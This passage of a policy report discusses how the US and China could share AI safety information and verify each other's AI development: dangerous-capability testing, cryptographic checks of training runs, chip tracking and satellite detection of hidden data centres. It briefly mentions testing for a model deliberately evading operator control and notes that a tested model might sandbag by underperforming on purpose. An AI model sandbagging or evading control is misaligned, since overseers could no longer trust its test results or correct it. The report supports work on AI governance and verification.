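| Published rules | Which duties developers have | Almost nothing | The text easily, enforcement only in part |
| Lists of feared risks | Which dangers the government says it takes seriously | Weak points that an attacker could use | Only by comparing them with rules and spending |
| Incident reports | Which safeguards failed and what the developer did next | Flaws that attackers can still exploit | Sometimes, if the incident affected the rival; it may never learn of unreported ones |
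| Testing methods | How thoroughly developers look for dangers | Knowledge that helps build a dangerous ability | Partly, by trying the methods on its own models |
| Test results | How dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work | How advanced the model is | Only with access to the same model |
| Model access | The model's abilities and weaknesses at first hand | The model itself, or enough answers to train an imitation | Yes, but not whether the developer has a better model in reserve |
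| Computing use | How large the training projects are | Company plans, military work and targets for attack | Partly from outside, otherwise through inspections or special equipment |

Much of the information in the first two rows is already public, including all 44 documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared. Some company white papers showed how Chinese firms applied the rules in practice. Using these documents required researchers fluent in both languages, so for this kind of information, people who can read the documents well are probably harder to find than the documents.

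A joint statement of fears could make each side's worries common knowledge, which separate publications cannot do. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, suggest that experts who meet privately should consider publishing a summary. They hope this could help prevent American and Chinese developers from both skipping safety measures because neither expects the other to take them. This version of Sheehan's argument requires no technical disclosure.

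Further down the table, the two governments already have different information about each other's AI. The US government can test DeepSeek's open-weight models without China's permission, but it has few Chinese safety reports to compare with the results. The Chinese government has long American safety reports but cannot fully check them, because American companies have not released the weights of most of their best models. Both gaps could be filled if the Americans opened their models and the Chinese published their tests, but the Americans would give up far more.

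Publishing the results of tests for dangerous abilities also reveals what a model can do. If a developer reports that its model can break into well-defended networks, a rival learns that the developer tests carefully and has a powerful weapon. In a close race, the weapon may well impress the rival more than the careful testing does.

### How a test can help build what it looks for

Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable subjects the two countries could discuss is how to test AI for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator's control. The pathogen example shows why testing for an ability may differ little from building it.

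Specialists testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon must first decide which steps are hardest, since a model that helps only with the easy ones adds little danger. A weapon maker who saw their list would know where to concentrate. The specialists also need a reliable way to score the model's answers. Developers often improve a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, so a good scoring method can also be used to train the model.

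Testers must also find out what a skilled user could do with the model. They may give it software tools, better instructions and further training until its performance stops improving. In the process, they learn both how dangerous the model is and how to get the best performance from it.

Sharing a test can also make it less useful, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass without making the model any safer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), therefore advises governments to keep at least part of their tests secret. But if no outsider can examine a test, it gives a rival little evidence that the other side is being careful.

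*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several dangers that negotiators can easily confuse. Joint safety research might make everybody's models more capable, or it might mainly help the country that is behind. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. A partner could also plant a hidden flaw in jointly built software. The paper concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals.

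### A quarter safer, slightly more capable

Sheehan's hypothetical technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Whether Americans should share it depends partly on who already has it. If it is new to both countries, both gain 2% and the gap between them hardly changes. If American developers already use it, sharing it narrows their lead.

An American official could object that even small gains matter in a close race. Giving a rival 2% would barely reduce a developer's 50% lead, but it would cut a 4% lead about in half.

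To weigh the two effects, suppose China has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that would also devastate the United States, and the technique reduces this to 3%. If the added capability raises China's chance of winning the race by half a percentage point, sharing makes sense even for an American who considers a Chinese win as bad as the catastrophe. If the race is close enough that it raises China's chance by three points, sharing makes sense only for someone who considers a Chinese win less than a third as bad as the catastrophe. The objection therefore holds when the race is close enough and a Chinese win seems bad enough, but it doesn't rule out sharing in general.

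The safety benefit is also less certain than it looks. If Chinese firms responded to a model that was a quarter less risky by using it a third more, the total risk would not change. A single percentage also can't describe a real technique's effect on safety, because a technique that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may do nothing to keep it under its operators' control.

When technical details are too risky to discuss, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead. This may reveal almost as much about what each side fears, because the procedural details that are hardest to fake can be shared without helping anyone make a pathogen.

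Guest and colleagues recommend that organizers set guidelines against sharing technical specifics, choose participants who will follow them, and keep the discussion focused on concepts. They also warn that a badly run dialogue could increase participants' interest in building powerful AI.

### Checking a training run

Most research on AI verification concerns agreements far more ambitious than anything Sheehan proposes, but the same tools could confirm some voluntary disclosures. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large AI projects could be reduced to levels that arms controllers had managed before. The comparison with nuclear arms control works best for AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors can look for chips much as they look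 for nuclear material.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, later worked out how such checks might operate. Their RAND working paper, which had not been through formal peer review, covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. One version of a check would run like this:

1. The developer declares a training run and lodges a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the code and data without revealing them.
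2. Inspectors choose part of the run, and a secure computer that both sides trust repeats it. A mismatch would suggest a false declaration.
3. Power meters and other sensors show whether the chips did more work than the developer declared.

Devices that record data passing between chips could provide a separate check, and so could security features inside the chips. Baker and colleagues add three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If fully developed, each of the six methods could verify compliance on its own, and a government could combine several in case one failed.

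None of the technical methods is ready. Many of the devices don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can frighten its employees or buy their loyalty.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence where a data centre connects to the outside world, instead of monitoring every chip. Inspectors would still need other tools to work out whether the recorded activity was allowed, and the method wouldn't cover data centres that a government hasn't declared.

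### A secret test on a secret model

Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement that could ease the problem of sharing tests. The two countries would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The Chinese side would send in an encrypted model, and the American side would send in a secret test. The computers would run the test and release only the result, so neither side would see what the other had sent. An earlier cryptographic commitment would show that the tested model was the one China actually used.

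Both governments would have to believe that the other's spies had not got into the building, the equipment or the software. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq to spy gives governments reason to distrust neutral institutions. China would also want proof that the secret test measured only what the Americans claimed and did not leak other information. The model might deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. And the Americans would learn something about its capabilities even from a simple pass or fail.

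A government also cannot fully check an advanced chip without destroying it, and adding new verification features to chips would take years. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer simpler devices outside the chip, which they think engineers might build and install after as little as several months of focused work.

Their estimates of what governments could verify vary widely:

| Type of agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
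|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing knowledge of risks is closest to Sheehan's proposal. Its main limit is that the country sharing the knowledge must accept that it could be misused. The more ambitious entries depend on political will that neither government has shown. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) still describes credible checks that protect everyone's secrets as something new tools could provide.

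Building the tools together might itself be a useful start. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests. A similar AI project could use an unimportant model and a harmless test, so that engineers from both countries could try to cheat the system before anyone relied on it.

### Inspecting data centres and finding hidden ones

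*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for controlling the chips that train advanced AI, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). The proposals include many ways to check known data centres, such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power-use measurements. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and confirm that they stayed off.

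Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for sites that inspectors know about. They leave aside law, commerce and sovereignty, which may well cause problems before technology does. A data centre that serves both a chatbot company and an army would be especially hard to open to foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues therefore urge governments to keep AI facilities away from military equipment now, before anyone asks to inspect them.

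New chips are relatively easy to track because very few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced logic chips. But tracking could be politically awkward, since a complete Chinese register would show Washington which chips had reached China despite US export controls.

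Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Of about 20.2 million AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Its survey of the largest data centres, which looked only for big and visible sites, had located only 15% of all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden sites with 100,000 chips each.

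Satellites can find large sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 10 megawatts of electricity and has cooling plants that look too large for its small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling similar to a hospital's or hotel's, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. When the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to spot data centres in satellite images, it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A government that tried to hide its site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

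How much this matters depends on what an agreement forbids. One of the strictest proposals comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence from being built prematurely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. If each chip managed 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit in about three days and the higher one in about eight years.

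A high limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it becomes less useful as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 6,250 after four years, and satellites could miss a site that small. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and hidden sites would become harder to find each time.

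Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either would do about a violation. Their findings are discouraging for a treaty between the two governments, but less so for Sheehan's talks, because he wants to know how carefully the leading developers work, and those developers are publicly known. A hidden military project would still limit what either government could conclude from the behaviour of well-known companies.

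### What governments know about their own companies

Unlike the American officials who described nuclear locks, negotiators on AI can disclose only what companies have told them or what they have found out themselves. A company's researchers may have seen a worrying result in an experiment, dropped a test because it did not work, or argued against a release and lost. Little of this has to appear in a published safety report. Baker and colleagues cite press reports that American developers have rushed releases and suppressed whistleblowers, so a government that relies on company statements may pass on an account that understates the risks.

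AI companies have reasons to keep quiet about dangers. Admitting one can lead to delays, lawsuits or new rules, and details of how a safeguard failed may help a competitor. A company may also not know it has something to disclose, as OpenAI did not for about a week after the attack on Hugging Face.

California's 2025 law gives American officials some of the information they lack. It requires large developers to report critical incidents, publish their safety plans, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries come close to a list of what the companies fear, but they go to the state's emergency office rather than to the federal officials who negotiate with Beijing. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymized annual summary of these reports, which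 Chinese officials will also be able to read.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which in 2024 signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Such agreements can give officials a close look at a model, but a company can decline to take part or limit what it shows.

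China's regulators have more power to demand information. According to Sheehan, experts from companies, universities and the government write the technical standards for the registration and testing that regulators require. The system was first used to control AI output online, but regulators have since used it for labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, more recently, AI agents.

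The tests still reflect that origin. A 2024 standard required developers of public chatbots to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which concerned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or people's legal rights. A regulator could receive all the results and learn almost nothing about whether the model could help make a pathogen. Chinese officials rely more on research institutes such as Shanghai AI Lab for that knowledge. In 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that presents itself as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The association can bring specialists to a meeting, but it is unclear whether it can make a company hand over a model or a test result.

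Either government could therefore tell the other in good faith that it knew of no serious incident when one had occurred. The choice of delegates thus matters more than in missile talks, where officials can at least count their own missiles. American officials who expect detailed questions about a model may have to bring the people who tested it. Those people work for competing companies and will be careful about what they say in front of their own government as well as China's.
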